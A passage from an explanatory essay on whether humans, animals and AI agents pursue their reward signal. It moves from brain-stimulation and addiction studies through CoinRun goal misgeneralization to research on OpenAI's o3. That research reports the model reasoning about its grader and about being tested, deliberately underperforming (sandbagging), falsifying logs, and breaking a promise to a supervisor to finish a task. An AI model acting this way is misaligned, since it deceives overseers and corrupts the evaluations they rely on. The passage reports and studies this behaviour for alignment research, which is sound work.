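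The 60% figure applies to mice in a bare chamber with a lever and little else to do. It is not an estimate of the proportion of animals, let alone people, who would give up everything for reward.

### Heath's patients and a woman with chronic pain

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes deep in patients' brains in 1950. In 1963 he reported on two men who each carried a box with three buttons connected to different places in the brain. One, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, and he also used it to stay awake. The other, who had epilepsy, found septal stimulation pleasant but most often pressed a button that stimulated the central thalamus, although this irritated him. He said it made him feel he was about to recover a memory, and he kept trying to grasp it.

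The best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with depression and a history of drug use. Heath reported in 1972 that B-19 pressed his septal button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, and protested when staff disconnected him.

One purpose of this treatment was to make B-19 heterosexual. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan stimulated B-19's brain while he watched heterosexual films, and they arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him while they recorded his brain activity through the electrodes. A psychiatric patient in his position probably could not freely refuse, and no medical need justified trying to change his sexual orientation.

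Heath's reports have other weaknesses as evidence. They describe a few severely ill people, without comparison patients, and Heath judged the results himself, expecting to find a pleasure centre. The counts of button presses are probably more trustworthy than his accounts of what the patients felt. A patient in a hospital room with an attentive doctor might also press the button often for reasons unrelated to reward.

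*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that one setting produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current. She sometimes begged her relatives to limit her access to it, and later demanded it back.

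Her behaviour is the clearest human example of someone pursuing reward to the detriment of other things she cared about. She still cared about them, or she would have had no reason to ask for help. But she had pain and other illnesses, so relief may have been part of the attraction, and we can't tell from a single case how common the response would be.

### Wanting something without enjoying it

The man with epilepsy pressed most often for a sensation he disliked. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has a theory that would explain this. He separates "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", a pull towards it that cues can trigger. He argues that dopamine mainly drives wanting.

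Berridge measures liking by the faces animals make. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. He and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens stopped eating on their own and would starve unless fed artificially, but still licked their lips normally at sugar. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

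On this theory, a person with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Berridge has suggested that B-19's electrode may have caused intense wanting with little pleasure. Facial reactions measure pleasure only indirectly and mainly for tastes, so they cannot show what B-19 felt. But the distinction between wanting and pleasure also fits Steinberg's rats, whose preference between two flavours did not change when dopamine stimulation accompanied one of them.

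The reward signal that trains a brain need not be the same as wanting or liking. The signal changes connections, so it affects what the animal does next time, whereas wanting affects what it does now and liking is how the result feels. The three normally occur together, since a good meal is pleasant, attracts the animal and teaches it where to eat. Someone who lives for pleasure may therefore receive a lot of reward without aiming at the signal that changes their brain. In 2026 slides on reward and human agency, de Font Reaulx describes a related tension in theories that treat people as reinforcement learners. In these theories, reward must be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal but also something a person could be trying to achieve, and it is far from obvious that one thing meets both requirements.

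### Users who never become dependent

Many more people have taken drugs than have had their brains stimulated with electrodes, and drugs act on some of the same circuits. For example, *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin makes rats stimulate their hypothalamus more readily. If experiencing a strong reward were enough to make it a person's main goal, most people who tried such drugs would become dependent.

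Anthony, Warner and Kessler's *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (1994) used interviews with a national sample of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many drug users became dependent.

| Drug | Share of people who had ever used it who had become dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
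| Cannabis | 9% |

These figures depend on people's memories and honesty, and on a household survey that would have missed many heavy users. They also count someone who tried cocaine once along with someone who used it for a year. A later American survey put the lifetime risk of dependence at about 68% for nicotine users and about 21% for cocaine users. In both kinds of estimate, most users of every drug in the table except tobacco avoided dependence. The strength of a drug's immediate effect is a poor guide to the risk of dependence, since smoking a cigarette is far less intense than injecting heroin.

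Rats also show restraint when they have an alternative. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats choose between a drug and contact with another rat. Nearly all chose the other rat, including those that had shown signs of addiction, but they chose the drug more often when the researchers delayed or punished the social contact.

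These experiments are evidence against the idea that drugs overpower everything else. They are less useful for deciding whether rats pursue reward, because sweetness and company are also rewarding. A rat that cared only about reward might choose the saccharin if it brought more reward, or brought it sooner. A person who expects a drug to feel wonderful but turns it down for something that will feel less good is better evidence of restraint.

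### Declining the experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a choice in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most people would decline to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

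Surveys have broadly supported Nozick. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reported that 84% of the students he surveyed said they would not connect to the machine. But many of them gave reasons that Nozick had meant to exclude, such as fear that the machine would break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, 46% wanted to stay, though nearly all should have chosen to leave if they cared only about living in contact with reality. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% wanted to stay. Much of the usual refusal to enter such a machine therefore seems to come from attachment to the life one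 already has.

This weakens the experience machine as evidence that people value reality for its own sake, but it hardly suggests that they maximise reward. A reward maximiser would willingly give up its present life for a more rewarding one. One commenter in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a LessWrong discussion, nonetheless thinks people do optimise for reward, only badly. On this account, someone considering the machine vividly imagines a grieving family, and the distress of that thought outweighs the pleasures they picture less clearly. The commenter expects better reasoners to plug in more often. That is testable in principle, but as it stands the theory can explain almost any refusal by saying that the person added up the rewards wrongly.

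### Turner on what reward does

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, offers another explanation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay gives the fullest argument that a learner trained by reward will usually come to care about something other than reward.

His main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward, and the brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, a process called credit assignment. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the nearby pizza shop and the slice on the plate. The person becomes more likely to think and act the same way next time. Reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward, but if the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetition could have turned them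 into someone who cares about reward.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This training strengthens the computations that lead it to recognise and pick up rubbish. Once the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it could press the button itself, but it can foresee that doing so would strengthen button-pressing and weaken its concern for tidiness. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason. Someone who loves their dog can foresee that heroin might make them stop caring about it, so their love for it now gives them a reason not to take the drug.

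The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning appears to rule this out, because certain algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose pizza is one step away and gives a reward of 10, while cocaine is 20 steps away and gives 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the pizza is worth 9 now and the cocaine 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, so the algorithm makes the agent go for the cocaine. Turner answers that the proofs assume an agent that explores every option thoroughly. A real agent that tried everything would soon die, and one that can foresee the effects of cocaine can decide never to try it.

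He also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. The same reasoning would imply that evolution produced people who want genetic fitness. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

The argument explains the human evidence rather well. Olds's rats stepped on the pedal by accident, and the woman with chronic pain had an electrode for another purpose. Neither had a chance to foresee what the reward would do to them. The mechanism works only in a learner that already has values and can predict how they might change, which a rat presumably cannot do. Turner remarks in the essay's notes that cocaine should be kept away from young children until they understand addiction.

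One of Turner's own notes poses a problem for his argument, however. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He then concedes that most people, offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward, most people would be reward optimizers, at least about pizza. Turner does not think pleasure and reward prediction error are the same, and Berridge's work supports him. But then neither pleasure-seeking nor its absence is much evidence about whether people pursue the training signal.

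### Seeking a reward one has never had

Turner wrote mainly about model-free learning, in which reward directly strengthens actions. Critics reply that an agent that plans can aim at a reward it has never experienced. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes Ring and Orseau's theoretical result that reinforcement-learning agents choose to use a "delusion box" to raise the reward they observe. Turner accepts that an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser would behave this way, but he doubts that training produces such agents.

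The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives a more practical example. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. A second network receives a record of its past rewards and trains on a game in which the rewarded lever sometimes changes. If the lever changes after training, when the network's parameters are fixed, it tries the old lever perhaps five times and then switches. If its input also included a sign showing which lever gives the reward, it could learn to switch without first trying the wrong one.

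The same model-free training method can produce both networks, so the method alone does not determine whether the result tracks reward. The second network chooses actions based on the reward they are likely to bring, which meets a minimal definition of pursuing reward. Tampering with the mechanism that delivers reward would still be a large step further, because the network has no way to represent that mechanism.

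Humans plan too, but Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that they do not automatically plan to get reward. In his account, a brain cannot use its reward function to evaluate an imagined event, so it plans with learned desires. Each prediction error changes how desirable the person finds whatever they were thinking about. Someone who has read about cocaine may be certain that it produces intense feelings and still feel little craving for it, because reading does not deliver the reward. He writes in *Reward button alignment* that a few doses make a person or animal want an addictive drug again.

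Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares only about reward. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one, though he is unsure whether the desire to feel good is exactly a desire for reward.

His explanation uses the same principle as the blocking experiments. A child learns early that eating sweets brings reward. When the child grows up and reads that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, the idea of those signals gains no appeal, because the idea of eating sweets already predicts the reward. The reward signal also comes too late to get credit, which tends to go to whatever came slightly before the reward. The thought of feeling good may still get some credit, which would make people want to feel good in addition to wanting food and friends.

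In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner moves a little towards his critics, saying that direct pursuit of reward now seems more likely to him than it did in 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking thoughts could not be strengthened early in training because a new learner has no concept of reward. He still finds this plausible for people, who come to value friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but he withdraws it for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system whose main goal is its reward signal.

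The claim that people "sometimes" pursue their reward signal is therefore true of a few people with brain electrodes and a minority of drug users, most of whom had already sampled the reward. First-time drug users are the best candidates for people who seek a reward they haven't tried, since many take a drug because friends have told them how good it feels. But they could be after the feeling, the company or the novelty, which are all ordinary human goals that the brain's reward signal helped to create. Wanting the signal itself, apart from anything it feels like, would be like wanting one's dopamine neurons to fire under anaesthetic, and there is little sign that anybody wants that.

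## Game-playing agents that missed the object they were rewarded for

Rats and people come to an experiment with innate drives and a long history of experience, so it is hard to say exactly which rewards shaped what they want. A game-playing agent starts with random parameters, and its programmers know every reward it has received. Evolution did not choose those rewards. If people ignore fitness only because selection and learning are separate processes, an agent trained directly on reward should pursue whatever it was rewarded for.

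### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and collecting it ends the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the end reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward during training, so nothing in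 those 200 million steps had favoured one over the other.

An agent that runs right will collect many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that alternated between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They thought skill at avoiding monsters and holes could explain the difference. In one level, they saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent got the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have attracted it a little.

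Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which raised the success rate to 71.70%. The algorithm compared unrewarded images from the new levels with the old training data and produced two guesses about what had earned the reward: the coin or the right-hand end. A person then had to pick one, because no learner could have worked out which was right from the training levels alone.

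When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games.

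| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

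In the maze with cheese, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

The keys resemble Yudkowsky's example of sugar. Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good policy. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting them, and it sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the ones displayed in its own inventory. Here the outdated drive came from learning within one lifetime.

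### The critic and the policy learned different things

Langosco and colleagues' agents had a policy and a critic that shared most of their network. The critic's reward predictions helped train the policy, but the policy didn't use them to choose moves.

A critic can predict reward accurately without representing what causes it. Langosco and colleagues discounted later reward by a factor of 0.999 per step. Leaving aside the rescaling of rewards during training, a coin worth 10 has a value of 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, if the agent will reach it in 100 steps, and about 9.90 if it will reach it in 10. On the training levels, the distance to the end wall gave the same values as the distance to the coin.

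To find out which of these the critic used, Langosco and colleagues compared its output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to the position just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had matched the critic's values, the agent would have stopped there or come back, but it went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In an earlier forum post, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe the policy as having replaced the reward with a simple rule about actions, "move right".

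Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different patterns from the same data. Their different tasks may explain this. Moving right was nearly always correct in training, so the policy hardly needed a landmark. The critic had to distinguish positions near the end from those far away, and the wall was a good landmark for that. Every successful level ended at the coin, so neither part was trained on positions beyond it.

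### Missing the coin without being indifferent to reward

An agent that wanted reward above all would still run past the coin if it wrongly believed that the end of the level produced reward, so running past doesn't by itself show indifference to reward. The permeable wall is better evidence, because there the agent left the position where its own critic predicted the most reward. The critic modelled the amount of reward fairly well in the training levels, but the agent did not pursue the reward that the critic predicted.

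An agent that fetched the coin from anywhere would not necessarily be pursuing reward, because CoinRun, like Singh and colleagues' grid, offers no way to get the reward without the rewarded object. The agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels came closer to what its designers wanted, but that is no evidence of whether it represented its reward.

It is also debatable whether running right counts as pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether some goal explains a path better than a fixed set of reactions does. On a small grid, their test gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. It gave a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route a probability of 0.0674. But they had scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.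 The CoinRun agent may have had something closer to a habit than a goal, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did.

These results count against a simple version of the reply to Yudkowsky, which says that fitness fails to become a goal only because brains never receive it, and that a learner that does receive a signal will come to pursue it. They fit Turner's view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. CoinRun supports a strict reading of item 16 better than human evolution does, because the reward acted directly on the network that failed to pursue it. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's pessimistic forecast, since the failure mostly went away once the trainers knew which levels to add. CoinRun is still a standard example, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) opens with it.

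### When agents start to use information about reward

The CoinRun policy's only input was the screen, which didn't display its reward. By contrast, the forum post *decision transformer interpretability* describes small networks that play simple grid games and take as input the total reward they should still obtain. A network plays well when this number is high but can play worse when it is lower, so it uses information about reward to choose its actions without seeking reward.

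*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026, preprint) trained models in a synthetic environment called MoneyWorld, where a display showed the model's payoff. The trained models pursued the displayed payoff even in kinds of task they hadn't met in training, and did worse at the real task as a result. They kept following the display when Che and Wu rewrote it. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest. Models can evidently learn to act on a display they can see, but the display may be just another object in the environment, like the coin. A model that follows the number after the experimenter changes it is pursuing the number, and may or may not have any idea of the process that trained it.

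*Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post and not a peer-reviewed paper, uses mathematics to ask when training will favour thinking about reward. It imagines a model that on each attempt at a task either reasons about how the grader will score it or just uses what it has learned about that task. If p is the probability of the first approach, the expected reward is:

p × (average reward when reasoning about the grader) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise)

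Suppose an agent reasons about the grader with probability p = 0.01, earning an average reward of 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it takes the ordinary approach. Its expected reward is 0.006 + 0.396 = 0.402. Reasoning about the grader earns more than this, so training makes it more common. But the ordinary approach gets 99% of the practice and may catch up before reasoning about the grader spreads. Once both earn the same, training no longer favors either.

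The post's simulations vary the number of different training environments from 1 to 10,000. In the main example, the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over from one environment to another, while task-specific skill hardly does. Each new environment therefore strengthens reasoning about the grader everywhere but improves task-specific skill mainly in that environment. With enough environments, reasoning about the grader becomes dominant. The lower its starting probability, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

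Variety therefore has a different effect here than in CoinRun, where the coin is the only thing that reliably goes with reward across many varied levels. Thousands of unrelated tasks may have no such object in common, but they all have something that grades them.

No agent was trained to get this result, and it depends heavily on the post's assumptions about transfer between environments. The post warns against taking the details too seriously. For instance, it assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader. One commenter objects that reasoning about the grader should carry some penalty, and another points out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks without being a way of seeking reward. Varied tasks might favour general skills like that instead.

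Another unreviewed forum post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, varies an agent's starting tendencies and is not about reward-seeking in particular. It finds that when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training can strengthen the agent's initial preference for one of them. Suppose an agent picks method A with probability 0.3, method B with probability 0.2, and otherwise takes an action that earns nothing. Both methods earn 1, so the average reward is 0.5. A standard learning rule changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. This gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, so A's lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. Something like this could have happened in CoinRun, since a new agent can stumble into moving right much more easily than it can learn to recognise a coin.

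Another 2026 post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, uses an equally simple task but tests a large language model. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed hints about its score instead of its instructions.

### Text predictors that estimate their own errors

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn only to predict text and receive no reward. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

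Suppose a network gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, and "snow" and "wind" 0.25 each. Its loss will be 0.69 if the next word is "rain" and 1.39 if it is either of the others, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04. This average is the prediction's entropy, and it is a good estimate of the coming loss if the probabilities are accurate. When the next word arrives as input, the network also has the information needed to calculate its actual loss on that prediction. Text predictors are unusual in this respect, since the single-parameter model had no way to determine its loss.

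In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for these quantities inside Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B, using both the pretrained version and the one trained further to act as an assistant. They grouped the network's internal states by the loss on the latest token, which measures how improbable the network had predicted that token to be, and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, as they also did for the entropy of the next prediction. So even the pretrained version carried information about its last error and its likely next one.

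The network also seems to use the first of these. When G. and Lindsey pushed its internal state towards the pattern for a surprising token, its next prediction became less certain, and pushing the other way made it more certain. This makes sense for a predictor, because the text after a surprising word is often hard to predict. But in the assistant version, pushing along the pattern for entropy hardly changed the output, so an experimenter can apparently read a quantity from a network that makes little use of it.

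Models may also have internal estimates of things other than the next token. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simple read-out from a model's internal states tracked how difficult a problem was, even after controlling for the problem's length and topic. The read-out tracked difficulty much better than the entropy of the first token did. This is weaker evidence about pretraining if the models had also learned from solving problems.

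A network can estimate its loss without trying to reduce it. A weather forecaster may know that her forecasts will be poor in April, but she can't make April more settled. A network in pretraining can lower its loss only by predicting better, because the text is already written and its outputs don't change it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner could learn this from its training, and pursued if the learner adopts the behaviour. During pretraining, the incentive to make text more predictable isn't even present.

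When the network later generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so a network that pursued low loss could drift towards repetitive text, which is very easy to predict. G. and Lindsey had the pretrained Llama continue passages from web pages, sampling each token with the probability the network gave it. The entropy of its predictions stayed roughly level. Entropy fell when they used settings that favour likelier tokens, but in that case the settings made the text more predictable. There were only 20 continuations per setting, but they give no sign that the network itself was steering towards predictable text.

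The assistant version is far more certain when it reads its own replies than when it reads web pages, with a median entropy of 0.02 compared with 1.74. G. and Lindsey think such differences arise partly because the model recognises its own text. In another model, OLMo-3, a similar effect appeared after training on fixed example replies, before any reinforcement learning, so a model can show it without learning from the consequences of its own outputs. A model does learn from those consequences in reinforcement learning, where trainers score text it wrote. If it can predict what they will reward, it can use that prediction to decide what to write.

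## Language models that reason about their grader

OpenAI's o3 and similar language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for thoughts about scoring. The CoinRun agent left no such record of why it ran past the coin. A language model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Even so, these transcripts, along with experiments that change what a model believes about its grader, are the most direct evidence so far on whether trained AI systems model their training signal.

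### Metagaming in o3

In a tabletop game, a player is metagaming if she has her character search for a hidden door only because she knows the person running the game likes them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the word to a model that reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the story of its task. For example, a model fixing a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. This counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and even if its guess about the scoring is wrong. In one transcript, o3 reasoned about what "the evaluation" might compute and then what "the training environment" might check, as though they were the same thing.

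Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They tested copies of the model saved at different points in this stretch on scenarios that tempt a model to lie, cheat or deliberately underperform. The share of samples in which the model's reasoning included a mention that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% at the end, although the training had included no such scenarios. On hard engineering tasks, no mentions of alignment tests appeared at any stage. But metagaming in the broader sense, measured by an automated monitor of the model's reasoning, increased on both kinds of task.

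The model also reasoned more about reward and more often searched its surroundings for a grader. In one scenario, it privately fills in a survey about possible upgrades and must then send a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Later checkpoints considered a wider range of ideas about what would be rewarded, and one wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". But the rate of misaligned actions in this test started high, went up and down during training, and ended close to where it began. Over the same period, the model rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

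In the log-falsification test, the model records readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Across checkpoints, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints wrote more about everything. The model also became no better at telling tests from real use when asked about transcripts afterwards, so it had probably become more inclined to think about oversight rather than better at detecting it.

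Another test suggests that this reasoning depends on how the score affects deployment. In one version, the model is told before answering difficult questions that developers won't deploy it if it scores above a threshold. In the other, they won't deploy it if it scores below that threshold. Both versions tell the model that it is being evaluated, but thoughts about being evaluated became more common over training only in the first, where the model had a reason to underperform.

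These counts probably miss some metagaming. Over training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or scoring it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after reading a great many transcripts, so a search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed them.

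### What alignment training left behind

OpenAI later trained o3 to behave in an aligned way before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare the last checkpoint from capabilities training with the released model on three tests.

| Test | Misbehaviour it looks for | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | Claiming to have finished the task | 62.1%, 58.3% | No figures given |
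| Sandbagging | Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Log falsification | Falsifying readings | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

Alignment training hardly changed how often the model thought about oversight in the coding task. In the sandbagging test, metagaming more than doubled and deliberate underperformance also rose. The model improved markedly on log falsification, perhaps because it learned to report honestly for good reasons, or perhaps because it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

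Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models. The high rates in the table come from scenarios that put a model in a dilemma, so they don't show how often it thinks about a grader when it handles everyday requests.

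### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model may write about its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing anything. The better test is whether the model would behave differently if it believed the grader rewarded something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what the model believed about its grader. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misaligned aims, and the rest at OpenAI.

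One version of their experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers pick a choice with no right answer. In the programming language Python, one can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions. It writes another 4,600 in which users prefer for-loops.
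3. The researchers train a copy of the model they are studying to predict the text of all these documents.
4. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewards for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader scores highly and what users like, but never how AI models respond, so a copy can't pass the test by imitating AI behavior described in them.

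The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards for-loops

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. If the model favored comprehensions regardless of what anyone else preferred, both copies might write them 70% of the time, and the gap would be zero. If it followed users instead, the first copy might write comprehensions 30% of the time and the second 80%, for a gap of −50 points.

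When averaging over many tests, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. The gap in the example becomes ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about 2.23. This gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36, whereas a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40, because it cuts the share of for-loops from 10% to 1%.

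The experiment includes a second party because a model might assume that everyone agrees with the grader. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that has learned only that the grader likes comprehensions could assume that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

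Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been much easier. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and found that the o3 checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preferences, but that this tendency didn't grow over training. They think the stated conflict makes the prompt look like a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, once treated it as one and wrote the code that users preferred. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would make its tendency look smaller. These are good reasons to distrust the easier method. But Højmark and colleagues also distrust it because it didn't show the increase they expected, so it is fair to note that two measures of the same thing disagree about the trend.

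### Sensitivity to the grader during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the document method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused stretch of o3's training. They used three choices of programming style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 programming tasks.

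On average, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. So the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more obedient to any authority it had read about.

The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but it probably shrank on programming tasks that came with an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues calculate a probability of nearly 1 that the average gap grew. This accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for how the results might vary if they trained all the copies again. They did repeat the training for one setting five times on a smaller model, which then wrote comprehensions in 82% to 86% of answers. The five runs shared most of their documents, so this narrow range probably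 understates the variation.

They then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one test, an agent needs a restricted editing tool to finish its task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
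|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and almost all of the gap between the two copies came from the one that learned the grader rewarded honesty. We would expect this if the model already assumed that finishing tasks earned reward, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect whatever the grader rewarded, so the comparison between the two copies matters more than either rate.

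The log-falsification test showed a similar pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

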